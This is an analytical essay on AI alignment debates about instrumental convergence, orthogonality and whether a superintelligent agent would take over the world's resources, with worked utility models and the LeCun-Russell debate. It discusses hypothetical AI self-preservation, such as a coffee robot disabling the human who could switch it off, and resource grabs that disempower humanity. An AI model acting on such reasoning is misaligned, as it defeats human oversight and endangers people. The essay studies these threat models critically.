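# Would a superintelligent agent reshape the world? How the answer depends on its preferences

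## The two claims and the terms they use

AI alignment is the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. One of its oldest disputes concerns a hypothetical superintelligent agent, which is a system that chooses actions to satisfy its preferences and does so far better than any human in nearly every field. Some researchers hold that, almost regardless of its goals, such an agent would quickly bring about large-scale world change, meaning that it would rearrange much of the matter, energy or institutions on Earth or beyond. The opposing view is that ability alone gives an agent no reason to change anything, so whether it would do so depends entirely on whether a changed world would better satisfy its preferences.

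In this debate, an agent prefers one outcome to another if it reliably picks actions that lead to the first when it could bring about either. Words such as "want" and "prefer" don't imply that the agent feels anything.

### The first claim: almost any goal leads to a changed world

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They also put together an online supplement with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. One of its pages, *Instrumental Convergence*, states the first claim about as strongly as anyone has.

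The page starts from an AI that cares about perhaps millions of strange things, where keeping humans alive and free is not the best way to achieve any of them. Such an agent would want to survive, because its goals will probably go unachieved otherwise. It would want no rival superintelligences, because they might force it to share the universe's resources. It would push its technology to the physical limit, improve its own software and "claim all of the stars as resources". Other things equal, it would prefer a plan that takes a week to one that takes a century, because less can go wrong in a week. None of this requires hostility towards people. MIRI compares such agents to drivers, who have different destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel.

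So the claim covers scope and speed as well as direction, and MIRI adds that the grim outcome is "relatively insensitive" to the details of what the AI wants. The claim has two hedges. First, the argument applies to "almost" any goal, and MIRI grants that an AI that cared deeply about humans is possible. Second, the agent wants the whole universe to itself because its preferences are open-ended, meaning that no limited amount of resources comes close to satisfying them.

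### The second claim: change follows only from preferences for it

A more capable agent can bring about a wider range of outcomes, but its capability doesn't determine which of them it prefers. If it prefers none of the outcomes it can bring about to what would happen anyway, it has no reason to act, even if it could take planets apart. The strongest form of the second claim is that this holds at every level of intelligence, so predicting large-scale change to the world from an agent's capability also requires a premise about what the agent wants.

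Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* explains the reasoning clearly, though it comes from the same circle as the first claim. Arbital is an online encyclopedia whose alignment pages Yudkowsky largely wrote. The entry gives the example of people on an airplane. They all have tickets, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they enjoy buying tickets or have a separate drive to do so. They bought tickets because they wanted to get somewhere. Similarly, an agent seeks resources because they help bring about something else it wants. Someone who treasures a particular oak tree will not cut it down for wood, even though most of the other preferences she might have had would favour cutting it down.

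Defenders of the first claim accept that the outcome depends on what the agent wants. In the *Transcript* of a follow-up session with the podcast Bankless, the interviewer asks why an AI could not fly off and leave the Earth alone, and Yudkowsky replies, "It could if it wanted to." The online post *But why would the AI kill us?* likewise makes its answer conditional on the AI having goals that "can be better achieved with more resources". The two sides disagree about how many preferences meet that condition, and how far they would push an agent that had them.

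### Goals, utility and the default outcome

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal, as money helps with travel. A utility function is a list of numbers that says how strongly an agent prefers each possible outcome. Since plans rarely have certain results, an agent compares them by expected utility: the average utility of a plan's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a plan leads to outcome 1 with probability p₁, to outcome 2 with probability p₂ and so on, then

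EU(plan) = p₁ × U(outcome 1) + p₂ × U(outcome 2) + …

The default outcome is what happens if the agent does nothing. The gain from acting is the expected utility of the agent's best available plan minus that of doing nothing.

Suppose a workshop holds ten paperclips and some machinery. Under plan A, the agent runs the machinery and ends up with 100 paperclips for certain. Under plan B, it melts down everything, including the ten paperclips, to build a bigger machine. This yields 300 paperclips with probability 0.6; otherwise nothing is left. Consider two agents with the same skills and beliefs. The first wants as many paperclips as possible, so its utility is the number of paperclips. The second wants at least ten, so its utility is 1 if there are ten or more and 0 otherwise.

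| Option | Result | Expected utility, first agent | Expected utility, second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 paperclips | 10 | 1 |
| Plan A | 100 paperclips | 100 | 1 |
| Plan B | 300 with probability 0.6, otherwise none | 0.6 × 300 = 180 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |

The first agent chooses plan B, and its gain from acting is 180 − 10 = 170. The second agent avoids plan B and has nothing to gain from plan A, so its gain from acting is zero. (The figures assume that it is certain about the ten paperclips. If it had any doubt, some plan for checking might score slightly higher than doing nothing.)

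### Where the idea of convergence comes from

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. It goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives". He defined these as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

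*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it will consider that a very bad outcome and act to prevent it. It will try to copy itself onto other machines. It will also try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because having more of these helps "for almost all goals". Nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts in the process.

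Omohundro used a theorem from economics to argue that an AI would have a utility function. In his summary, an agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility or else be open to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel and never ending up better off. A system that can rewrite itself would notice such weaknesses and remove them where the repair took few enough resources. Self-Aware Systems' later *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's own website, repeats both the argument and its qualification that systems act on the drives unless something explicitly contradicts them.

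The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name and its standard wording. Some things, he argued, would raise the chances of an agent achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, and so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He was wary of the word "drive". Filing a tax return is useful to people with very different aims, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. His list has five entries, most of them with exceptions attached:

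- Self-preservation. An agent whose final goal reaches into the future can usually do more for it by still being there. Software that can copy itself may care little about any one copy.
- Goal-content integrity, or keeping one's present final goals. A later self with other goals would work for other things. Even so, an agent might change its goals deliberately, for instance to become a partner that others can trust.
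- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning makes for better decisions, though an agent with reliable advisers may not need it. Bostrom's example of an exception is the sea squirt larva, which attaches itself to a rock and then digests part of its own brain.
- Technological perfection, meaning more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values. The agent has to weigh the benefits against the cost of obtaining the technology and learning to use it.
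- Resource acquisition.

Bostrom treated the last item most carefully. The value of resources to an agent depends on what its technology lets it do with them. An agent with mature technology could turn raw matter and energy into computers, backup systems or defences, and could easily find uses for more than one planet's worth. Resources would also become easier to collect. Once the agent could build von Neumann probes, spacecraft that make copies of themselves from the material they find, a single successful launch would open up a large part of the observable universe, provided that nobody else lived there. With so little effort required, even resources of marginal value could be worth collecting. Bostrom concluded that an "extremely wide range" of final goals would lead a superintelligent singleton, meaning an agent with no serious rivals or opposition, to seek resources without limit.

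The conclusion does not apply to every agent. Expanding may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks an efficient way to do it, lacks the technology to turn raw matter into something useful, or has competitors of similar power. An agent that starts late may find that others have already taken everything within reach. Bostrom admitted that nobody yet fully understood the strategic considerations that arise when an agent is unsure whether other superintelligences exist. He also did not think anyone could use the thesis to predict the particular steps an agent would take, since a superintelligence might well find ways of getting resources that no human has thought of.

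### The orthogonality thesis

The second thesis in Bostrom's paper, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, not wisdom or reasonableness in some richer sense. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his own pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. One may call this man irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner. Bostrom allowed some minor exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be stupid may soon make itself less intelligent.

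Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. The weak form is that, for any goal computation can handle, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or defective. The entry supports this with a thought experiment in which aliens pay humanity a million dollars for every paperclip. People could work out how to make many paperclips without special difficulty, and they would still remember to eat and do research. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same thinking without the payment.

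Orthogonality is a thesis about possible designs, and it leaves open which of them anyone will build. MIRI makes a separate, empirical claim that present methods can produce an enormous variety of goals, in ways that researchers struggle to predict. Both sides can use orthogonality. The first claim requires that being intelligent does not guarantee that an agent will care about people, and orthogonality implies this. But it also implies that no degree of intelligence guarantees a preference for rearranging the world. If final goals can be almost anything, predictions about what an agent with unknown goals would do must rest almost entirely on instrumental convergence.

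### Three strengths of the convergence thesis

What follows from instrumental convergence depends on which version of the claim is true. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separated three versions that discussions often treat as one.

The weakest claim, which he called Goal Realization, is that some things would make a final goal more likely to be achieved, across a wide range of goals and situations. This is a claim about means and ends, and it is fairly easy to believe for something as general as resources.

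Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things. Thorstad pointed out that Bostrom asserts the first claim and infers the second from it, and that this inference needs defending. Agents have many goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A utility function covers everything an agent cares about, so a plan that greatly advances one goal can still have low utility overall. Thorstad also raised, but set aside, the prior question of whether artificial agents will have and optimise goals in the required sense at all.

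Arbital also points out that an agent may not pursue something useful if a better option exists. A $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco is better than staying at home for a traveller who wants to get there, but a sensible traveller buys the $400 ticket. It is therefore not enough to show that a strategy is better than doing nothing. The strategy has to be part of the best available plan for most goals. Arbital's rough test for "most" is to take all short computer programs that could serve as workable utility functions and ask whether a plan involving the strategy would be best according to at least 90% of them. The answer rests on intuition, though several researchers have since tried to prove related results formally.

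In Thorstad's third version, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue things such as power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control of its future. Most people pursue money to some extent. Far fewer would seek great power if doing so seriously harmed others, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over all of humanity, partly because they fear failing, but also because most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing. Anyone defending this version has to show that the agents would care so little about the consequences for people that they would accept them to gain power.

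The argument that AI will disempower humanity depends on this third version. So does MIRI's picture of an agent that claims the stars, which also requires an assumption about timing, since an agent could pursue power to a catastrophic degree and still take centuries to do so.

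## What ability adds and what preferences add

An agent has a reason to change the world only if its gain from acting is above zero. With u for the agent's utility function and E for expected value, the gain is

G = max E[u(plan)] − E[u(doing nothing)]

where the maximum runs over every plan available to the agent. Doing nothing counts as one of those plans, so G is never negative. If all the alternatives are worse, the agent does nothing and G is zero.

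An agent's ability determines which plans are on its list. A more capable agent can carry out every plan a less capable one can, plus others. Adding plans can raise the best score on the list but can't lower it. So if the agent's preferences and the default outcome stay the same, more ability never reduces G.

When the added ability is foresight, the rule that ability never lowers G holds only on average. The paperclip maximiser in the workshop expected to gain 170 from plan B, which had a 0.6 chance of working. Suppose it could tell in advance whether the bigger machine would work. If the machine would work, the maximiser gains 290. If not, it falls back on plan A and gains 90, which is less than the 170 it expected without foresight. Its average gain with foresight is 0.6 × 290 + 0.4 × 90 = 210, which is more than 170.

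For two kinds of agent, G stays at zero however capable they become. One is indifferent between all outcomes. If every outcome has a utility of 5, every plan has an expected utility of 5, and so does doing nothing. The other ranks the default outcome first, so no plan can lead to anything better. (An agent that wants the world kept as it is today is a different case, because the world goes on changing while the agent does nothing.)

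The indifferent agent has no reason to either act or keep still. If it chose at random, it might well break something. But rearranging a planet takes a long series of steps that build on each other, and an agent that chose every step at random would be very unlikely to complete the series. Only a preference could make an agent of this kind consistently choose the steps that lead there.

Some AI systems keep ability and preferences in separate parts. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes one such system, PlaNet, built by Hafner and colleagues in 2018. PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions. A transition model predicts where each sequence would lead, and a reward model estimates how much reward it would bring. Improving the transition model makes PlaNet a better planner but doesn't change which outcomes the reward model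 scores highly. Ngo and colleagues point out that if the reward model is biased, a better transition model can make the agent's behaviour worse, because the agent pursues the wrong goal more competently. If the reward model gave every sequence the same score, even perfect predictions would give PlaNet no basis for choosing.

### Why most agents would gain something

A gain of zero may still be uncommon. G is zero only if the agent prefers nothing it can bring about to the default outcome, which is just one of very many outcomes. *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues similarly that humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem", so a world left to humans will seldom be the one that an agent with other aims would pick.

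A simple model shows how strong the argument is. Suppose an agent can bring about any one of n outcomes with certainty, and one of them is the default. Draw the utility of each outcome independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The default is then worth 1/2 on average. The best of the n outcomes is worth less than x only if all of them are, which has probability xⁿ, and this makes the average value of the best outcome n/(n + 1). The expected gain is therefore

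n/(n + 1) − 1/2

| Reachable outcomes (n) | Expected gain | Chance that the default is the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.499 | 0.001 |

An agent that can reach only the default outcome gains nothing by acting. If agents could choose from a thousand outcomes, only one in a thousand would be content to do nothing. This is the strongest argument for the first claim, and it requires no assumptions about hostility, survival or power.

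How much ability adds also depends on the shape of the agent's preferences. In the model, most of the gain comes from the first ten outcomes, and going from a thousand to a million adds only about 0.001, because no outcome can be worth more than 1. If the utilities instead came from an exponential distribution with an average of 1, which has no upper limit, the expected gain would be 1.93 for ten outcomes and 6.49 for a thousand, and it would keep growing as the number of outcomes increased.

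The assumption of independence is the weakest part. Two worlds that differ by the position of one pebble are different outcomes, but hardly any agent would value them differently. Suppose the thousand outcomes fall into four groups, and the agent is indifferent within each group. It then effectively has only four options, and the expected gain drops to 4/5 − 1/2 = 0.3. If everything it can reach falls into the same group as the default, the gain is zero. The gain therefore depends on how many of the differences between outcomes the agent cares about.

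Outcomes can also be partly similar. If 90% of each outcome's utility comes from a part that all the outcomes share, and 10% from a part drawn separately for each, the shared part cancels when the agent compares two outcomes. The gain therefore falls to a tenth of what it was, about 0.05 for a thousand outcomes, but the default is still the best outcome only one time in a thousand.

An agent won't act if the gain is smaller than the utility it loses by acting. A plan's expected utility already includes this loss, but it helps to consider it separately. Suppose any action reduces the agent's utility by c. With very many independent outcomes to choose from, the best is worth almost 1, so the agent acts if the default is worth less than 1 − c. About 80% of agents act if c is 0.2, and about 40% if c is 0.6. In the version where outcomes share 90% of their utility, no two outcomes differ by more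 than 0.1, so a reduction of 0.1 is enough to stop every agent.

Better technology would save a superintelligent agent energy and reduce its risk of failure. It wouldn't weaken an objection that comes from the agent's own preferences, as in Thorstad's bank example, where he objects to the robbery because he cares about the people it would harm. Greater ability can still lead the agent to override such an objection by raising what it stands to gain. In what Thorstad calls "rapid swamping", the agent values some goal so strongly that a feasible amount of success outweighs the disempowerment of humanity. Whether that happens depends on whether the value of success keeps rising as more of it becomes feasible, or levels off before it outweighs the objection.

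A positive G also doesn't determine how much the agent would change. For example, an agent may gain a great deal by moving one cup to another shelf and nothing more by taking the planet apart. The counting argument makes it likely that a capable agent with arbitrary preferences would do something. To conclude that the agent would change the world on a large scale, a defender of the first claim must also show that the best plans for most preferences use a lot of matter and energy.

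According to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Chapter 5 argues that slightly wrong preferences would be enough for AIs to "prefer a world without us in it". Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that training an AI to be more capable tends to give it wants of its own.

### LeCun, Zador and the robot that fetches coffee

Several well-known AI researchers debated this publicly in 2019. On 26 September, *Scientific American* published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, in which Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in the history of primates. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means but not the goal, they argued, and no more produces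 a drive to dominate "than horns do". They attributed animals' survival instinct to natural selection, which AI systems never went through. They also gave the example of orangutans, which are among the most intelligent animals but live mostly alone, and whose females don't seek dominance.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a Facebook thread in which LeCun posted the article and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied. Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the agent off, with some probability "however small", and the agent can press a button that switches off the human. The optimal solution includes pressing the button, even though nobody has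 given the agent a survival instinct or any desire for power.

To put the example in terms of G, suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human switches the robot off with probability 0.01. The robot's expected value is 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing has no downside for the robot, so a gain of 0.01 is enough to make it press the button.

Zador replied that pressing would be risky, because other humans might retaliate or might have built robots to protect people from robots. If pressing carries a 5% risk that someone destroys the robot before the coffee arrives, its expected utility is 0.95, and the robot does better to leave the human alone. Zador added that an omnipotent robot would have endless other ways to stay switched on, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he had only described the optimal solution to the problem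 as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. I think Russell has the stronger argument on this last point, since the force field would leave the human alive but no longer in control.

LeCun gave five replies. Two concern what humans could do against a superintelligent machine. He argued that it would be physically vulnerable, and that a second machine designed only to neutralise it would win if the two had similar computing resources. The other three concern the machine's preferences. He argued that a robot sent to fetch coffee has no further use for self-preservation once it has delivered the coffee. He also said nobody would be "unbelievably stupid" enough to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards in it, which he compared to building cars without brakes. Finally, he argued that the machine's makers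 could add new terms to the objective when they noticed bad behaviour.

Russell thought this underestimated how easily people choose the wrong objective. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell took this as proof that a company had already put a bad objective into a very powerful system. LeCun saw it as an ordinary correction of a mistake. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the discussion, concluded that the disagreement was about whether people can handle the gap between the objectives they give machines and what they really want. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving this problem, but that Russell would not.

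LeCun and Zador were right that intelligence by itself gives an agent no drive to dominate, as the indifferent agent shows. But their article also suggests that a machine without a survival instinct won't fight to survive, which doesn't follow. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Alexander Turner observed that even if evolution leads to a survival instinct, an agent that didn't evolve could still have one. Their argument also overlooks agents like the one in Russell's example, which protects itself only so that it can fetch coffee.

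Russell's example proves less than he claimed, though. In an earlier interview with *Vanity Fair*, he said that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself. An agent has no such reason if its goal is to be switched off, or if it ranks the default first and the default includes being switched off. The coffee robot presses the button because its utility function contains only coffee. It would stop if the function also included a large enough penalty for harming people. Even without that penalty, the robot only removes one obstacle and does not reshape the world.

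*Fetch The Coffee!* (2019), a blog post written in response to the thread, makes a better argument for LeCun's side than he did. It compares two robots. The first is a Roomba with a cup holder, whose programmers have settled in advance what coffee is and where to take it. It could scald someone, but it won't take over the world. The second can follow instructions that nobody prepared it for, so it has to work out for itself that it shouldn't freeze the coffee to prevent spills and that a photograph of coffee won't do. A robot that can work this out would presumably also see that nobody wants a person killed for coffee, so a general understanding of requests may bring some safeguards with it.

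Thorstad tried something like this on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Understanding what people want is an ability, so a machine could predict that people would object and still have a utility function that gives their objections no weight. One commenter on *Fetch The Coffee!* argued roughly this, saying that the second robot's real goal is whatever its makers managed to specify as "satisfying requests", and that you can't tell what that is from its skill with coffee. GPT-4o's answer shows that the model can identify which considerations matter to people, but it is weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do when acting on its own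 preferences.

Turner argued that both camps should have been asking how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that training produces an agent that seeks it. The answer depends on the environment and on what one believes about the agent's likely objective. A single example, such as a coffee robot or an orangutan, can't establish these probabilities.

### Would it act simply because it can?

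Willem Fourie's work might seem to give ability a larger role. In the first version of *Instrumental goals in advanced AI systems* (2025), he proposed that tendencies such as power-seeking in AI systems are "per se outcomes of their constitution rather than accidental malfunctions". "Per se" is Aristotle's term for what a thing does because of its own nature, as an acorn grows into an oak. If AI systems sought power by nature, it would be fair to say that a powerful enough system reshapes the world because it is able to.

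The revised version of 2026, *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, does not support that reading. Fourie now writes that what artefacts do as artefacts is not per se in Aristotle's strict sense, because people impose their ends on them from outside. Wood burns by its own nature, for example, but becomes a bed only because someone makes it into one. He explains instrumental goals by hypothetical necessity, meaning what must be the case for some end to be achieved, as a house requires bricks and beams. Similarly, if training rewards long-range planning and the system then operates where resources are scarce, acquiring resources can become necessary even though no designer asked for it. This necessity exists only if the end does, which is the second claim in Aristotle's vocabulary.

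Hypothetical necessity is also a poor basis for predicting that an agent would take everything. A house requires bricks, but not all the bricks there are. To conclude that an agent will keep collecting resources, we need to know that it has an end that more resources always serve better, and that depends on its preferences.

Fourie allows for a second route, which comes closer to acting without a reason. Aristotle's example is a man who goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Similarly, training, infrastructure and users' requests may interact in a complex AI system in ways that nobody foresaw, and the result may look like the pursuit of an instrumental goal even though no final goal required it. Such outcomes could do damage, but Fourie describes them as contingent and impossible to predict fully, so they can't support a forecast that nearly all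 superintelligent agents would change the world in the same direction.

Fourie concludes that developers should manage instrumental goals rather than expect to eliminate them as if they were bugs. His argument is conceptual, and he reports no experiments. He suggests, among other things, limiting how far ahead a system plans, so that it has less need to acquire resources and preserve itself to achieve its goals. This suggestion makes sense only if those tendencies depend on what the system is trying to achieve and by when.

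## Using resources from places the agent does not care about

A preference about one place can give an agent a reason to change another place, because it may be able to use the energy and materials there. Someone who wants a warm house may cut down trees for firewood without having any opinion about the forest. If most goals work like this, an agent could rearrange places that its final goals are not about.

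In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who both worked at MIRI, turned this idea into a set of theorems. They said the proofs are not difficult. The theorems are useful mainly for their conditions, which specify when an agent would take resources from a place it doesn't care about.

### A world divided into regions

The model divides the world into a finite number of regions, each in one of a finite number of states. At every time step, the agent chooses an action for each region. A region's next state depends only on its current state and the action taken there.

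The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may use resources up, return them, or yield new ones, and anything the agent doesn't assign stays in the pool. Resources here include not only energy and matter, but also things like a machine that turns one material into another, or a spacecraft that lets the agent act in a region it couldn't reach before. The regions affect each other only through this shared pool.

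The agent's utility depends on the final state of the world and adds up over the regions:

U = U₁(state of region 1) + U₂(state of region 2) + … + Uₙ(state of region n)

The agent picks the feasible strategy with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if that region's term has the same value in every state. Anything the agent does in such a region is purely instrumental.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions in one region a "cheap lunch" if every action returns all the resources it used and at least one action yields something new. Even their own example, building solar panels, doesn't meet this definition, because the step that uses energy doesn't return it. The energy is returned only later, once the panels are running.

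Their main theorem has four conditions:

1. The agent is indifferent to the region.
2. The region offers a cheap lunch, and the agent can carry it out without taking resources away from its plan for the other regions.
3. The cheap lunch supplies, in time, the resources which that plan needs.
4. The plan achieves more in the other regions than the agent could achieve there without any resources from this one.

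If all four hold, every optimal strategy includes at least one action that extracts resources from the region. The proof compares two strategies. In the first, the agent takes nothing from the region, so elsewhere it is limited to what it can achieve without those resources. In the second, it takes the cheap lunch and does better elsewhere. The region contributes the same utility either way, so the second strategy has higher total utility.

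Without the fourth condition, Benson-Tilsen and Soares could prove only that some optimal strategy takes the resources. Another optimal strategy might leave them alone, because taking something useless neither helps nor hurts.

Another theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. The agent still extracts the region's resources if using them increases the utility it can get from the other regions by more than Δ.

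These results are weaker than the paper's summary that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources". One extraction is enough to satisfy the theorem, even if the agent only puts up a single solar panel in an empty field and leaves everything else alone. To show that the agent strips the whole region, one also has to assume that each further unit is worth taking.

### The toy universe, with numbers

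The paper's example, the Bit Universe, makes that extra assumption. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step in each region, the agent can burn a 0 or 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or back. Its utility is the number of 1s, with a separate weight for each region.

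Suppose there are two regions of ten bits each. People live in the home region, where every bit starts as 1. Every bit in the factory region starts as 0, and each 1 there is worth one unit of utility to the agent. The agent starts with no energy.

If the agent leaves the home region alone, it has to burn factory bits to get energy. It can burn five to set the other five, so it ends up with five 1s. If it burns all ten home bits instead, it can set all ten factory bits. An agent indifferent to the home region therefore gains 5 by burning everything in it.

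Now let the agent also value each 1 in the home region at w.

| Value of each home bit (w) | Utility if it spares the home region (5 + 10w) | Utility if it burns the home region | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Burn |
| 0.4 | 9 | 10 | Burn |
| 0.6 | 11 | 10 | Spare |

The agent switches at w = 0.5 because it takes two home bits to get one more 1 in the factory. One provides the energy to set a factory bit that the agent would otherwise have burned, and the other replaces the energy that burning it would have provided. The theorem gives the same threshold, since Δ is 10w here and the agent burns the region if 10 is more than 5 + 10w, which means w is less than 0.5.

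Small changes to the example show what each assumption contributes:

- Resources have to carry over. If the agent could spend home energy only at home, it would still end up with five 1s in the factory and would have no reason to burn anything in the home region.
- Extraction has to be worth its cost. Suppose reaching the home region takes six units of energy. The agent would have to burn six factory bits before setting out, which leaves only four to set, so it does better to stay where it is. This is true even though the trip would bring back ten units of energy for six. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of the result, includes this condition: the resources must be worth more than it costs to extract them.
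- More has to be useful elsewhere. If seven of the factory bits are already 1, the agent needs only three units of energy to finish. It burns three home bits and has no reason either to burn or to spare the other seven. Many goals may be like this, with a point beyond which more resources hardly matter.

The additive utility function also matters. It can't represent a preference for 1s made without burning anyone's home, because that preference depends on how the final state came about.

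Caring about a region doesn't necessarily protect it, either. If the people in the home region liked a mixture of 0s and 1s, an agent with a small w would burn their bits, and one with a large w would change their 0s to 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that for any positive w, at most one 0 remains in the region at the end. They conclude that a powerful agent would interfere with human-occupied regions whether or not it had preferences about them. But this conclusion depends on the kind of preference in the example. The general model also allows a utility function that ranks the region's present state highest, and an agent with a strong enough preference of that kind would leave the region alone.

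Benson-Tilsen and Soares also acknowledge that their agent has unlimited computation to find the best strategy and stands outside the world it acts on. We therefore can't use their model to predict when an agent with ordinary limits would start to behave this way.

### What it would cost to spare Earth

The physicist Frank Tipler argued in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an indifferent agent can take resources from both Earth and the asteroids, so it will leave Earth alone only if stripping it uses more resources than it yields. They estimate that a square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living things.

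By these figures, burning the biosphere would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same land. That could matter to a new AI that needed energy quickly. An agent that had enclosed the Sun in solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) would collect the same amount in less than a thousandth of a second.

For such an agent, the larger cost is the light that Earth needs. At Earth's distance d from the Sun, sunlight has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth, with radius r, blocks a disc with an area of πr². Its share is therefore

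πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Suppose the agent's utility is the share of the Sun's output that it captures, plus a bonus b if Earth keeps its light. Capturing everything is worth 1, and leaving a gap for Earth is worth 1 − 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ + b. The agent leaves the gap if b is greater than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If b is exactly zero, it doesn't.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), argued that superintelligences would not leave Earth even the small share of the Sun's light that it receives. He was answering effective accelerationists, a loose online movement in favour of faster AI development, some of whom claimed that the size of the Solar System would keep Earth safe. He compared the Sun's output to Bernard Arnault's fortune of $170 billion, of which Earth's share would be about $77. Arnault won't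 send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. He might spend it on something he wanted, but his wealth would explain very little about why he bought it.

Yudkowsky also considered whether people could pay for their sunlight. Economists since Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In his example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make its own hot dogs and buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If they specialise and trade, they need 25 and 45. But this only compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking Sylvania's land. To buy their sunlight, people would have to use it to make something worth more to the agent than what the agent could make with the same light. Similarly, after cars arrived, many horses were sent to glue factories because their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping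 them.

The argument works for an agent that doesn't care about humans at all, provided that it wants all the sunlight it can get and gains nothing else by leaving the gap. The argument is also narrow, as Yudkowsky stressed. He added that if an AI did want to keep people alive, they wouldn't need a large Solar System. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

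### How far a slight concern would go

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already challenged the assumption of zero concern in a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. Sparing them would mainly delay the AI, since the fastest possible industrial expansion would wreck the climate and other things people need to survive. He thought keeping Earth livable would slow the AI down by something like a month. For comparison, a month is about eight trillionths of ten billion years.

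Christiano argued that with so few resources at stake, the outcome depends on whether the AI has even a slight preference for helping or harming humans. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and societies spend far more than that protecting animals or honouring gods that most of the people paying don't believe in. He expected an AI's preferences to be messy and saw many ways it might come to care a little about the civilisation that built it. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the field, agreed with nearly all of this.

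Soares replied that his post was only about a completely indifferent AI. He also thought that getting an AI to care even slightly about humans, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. An AI that cared about something resembling humans might replace humans with an improved imitation.

Christiano has the stronger argument about resources. If sparing people takes a billionth of an AI's resources, anyone who confidently predicts that the AI won't do it must be confident that its concern for them is below a billionth, and neither Yudkowsky nor Soares offers a measurement that could support this. Soares's objection is about what the AI's concern is for, so showing that sparing people takes few resources doesn't answer it. Wei Dai raised a darker version of this objection in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that if an AI can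 have a trillionth of a preference for protecting weak agents, it can also have a trillionth of a preference for watching its enemies suffer, and he thought the combined result might be worse than death.

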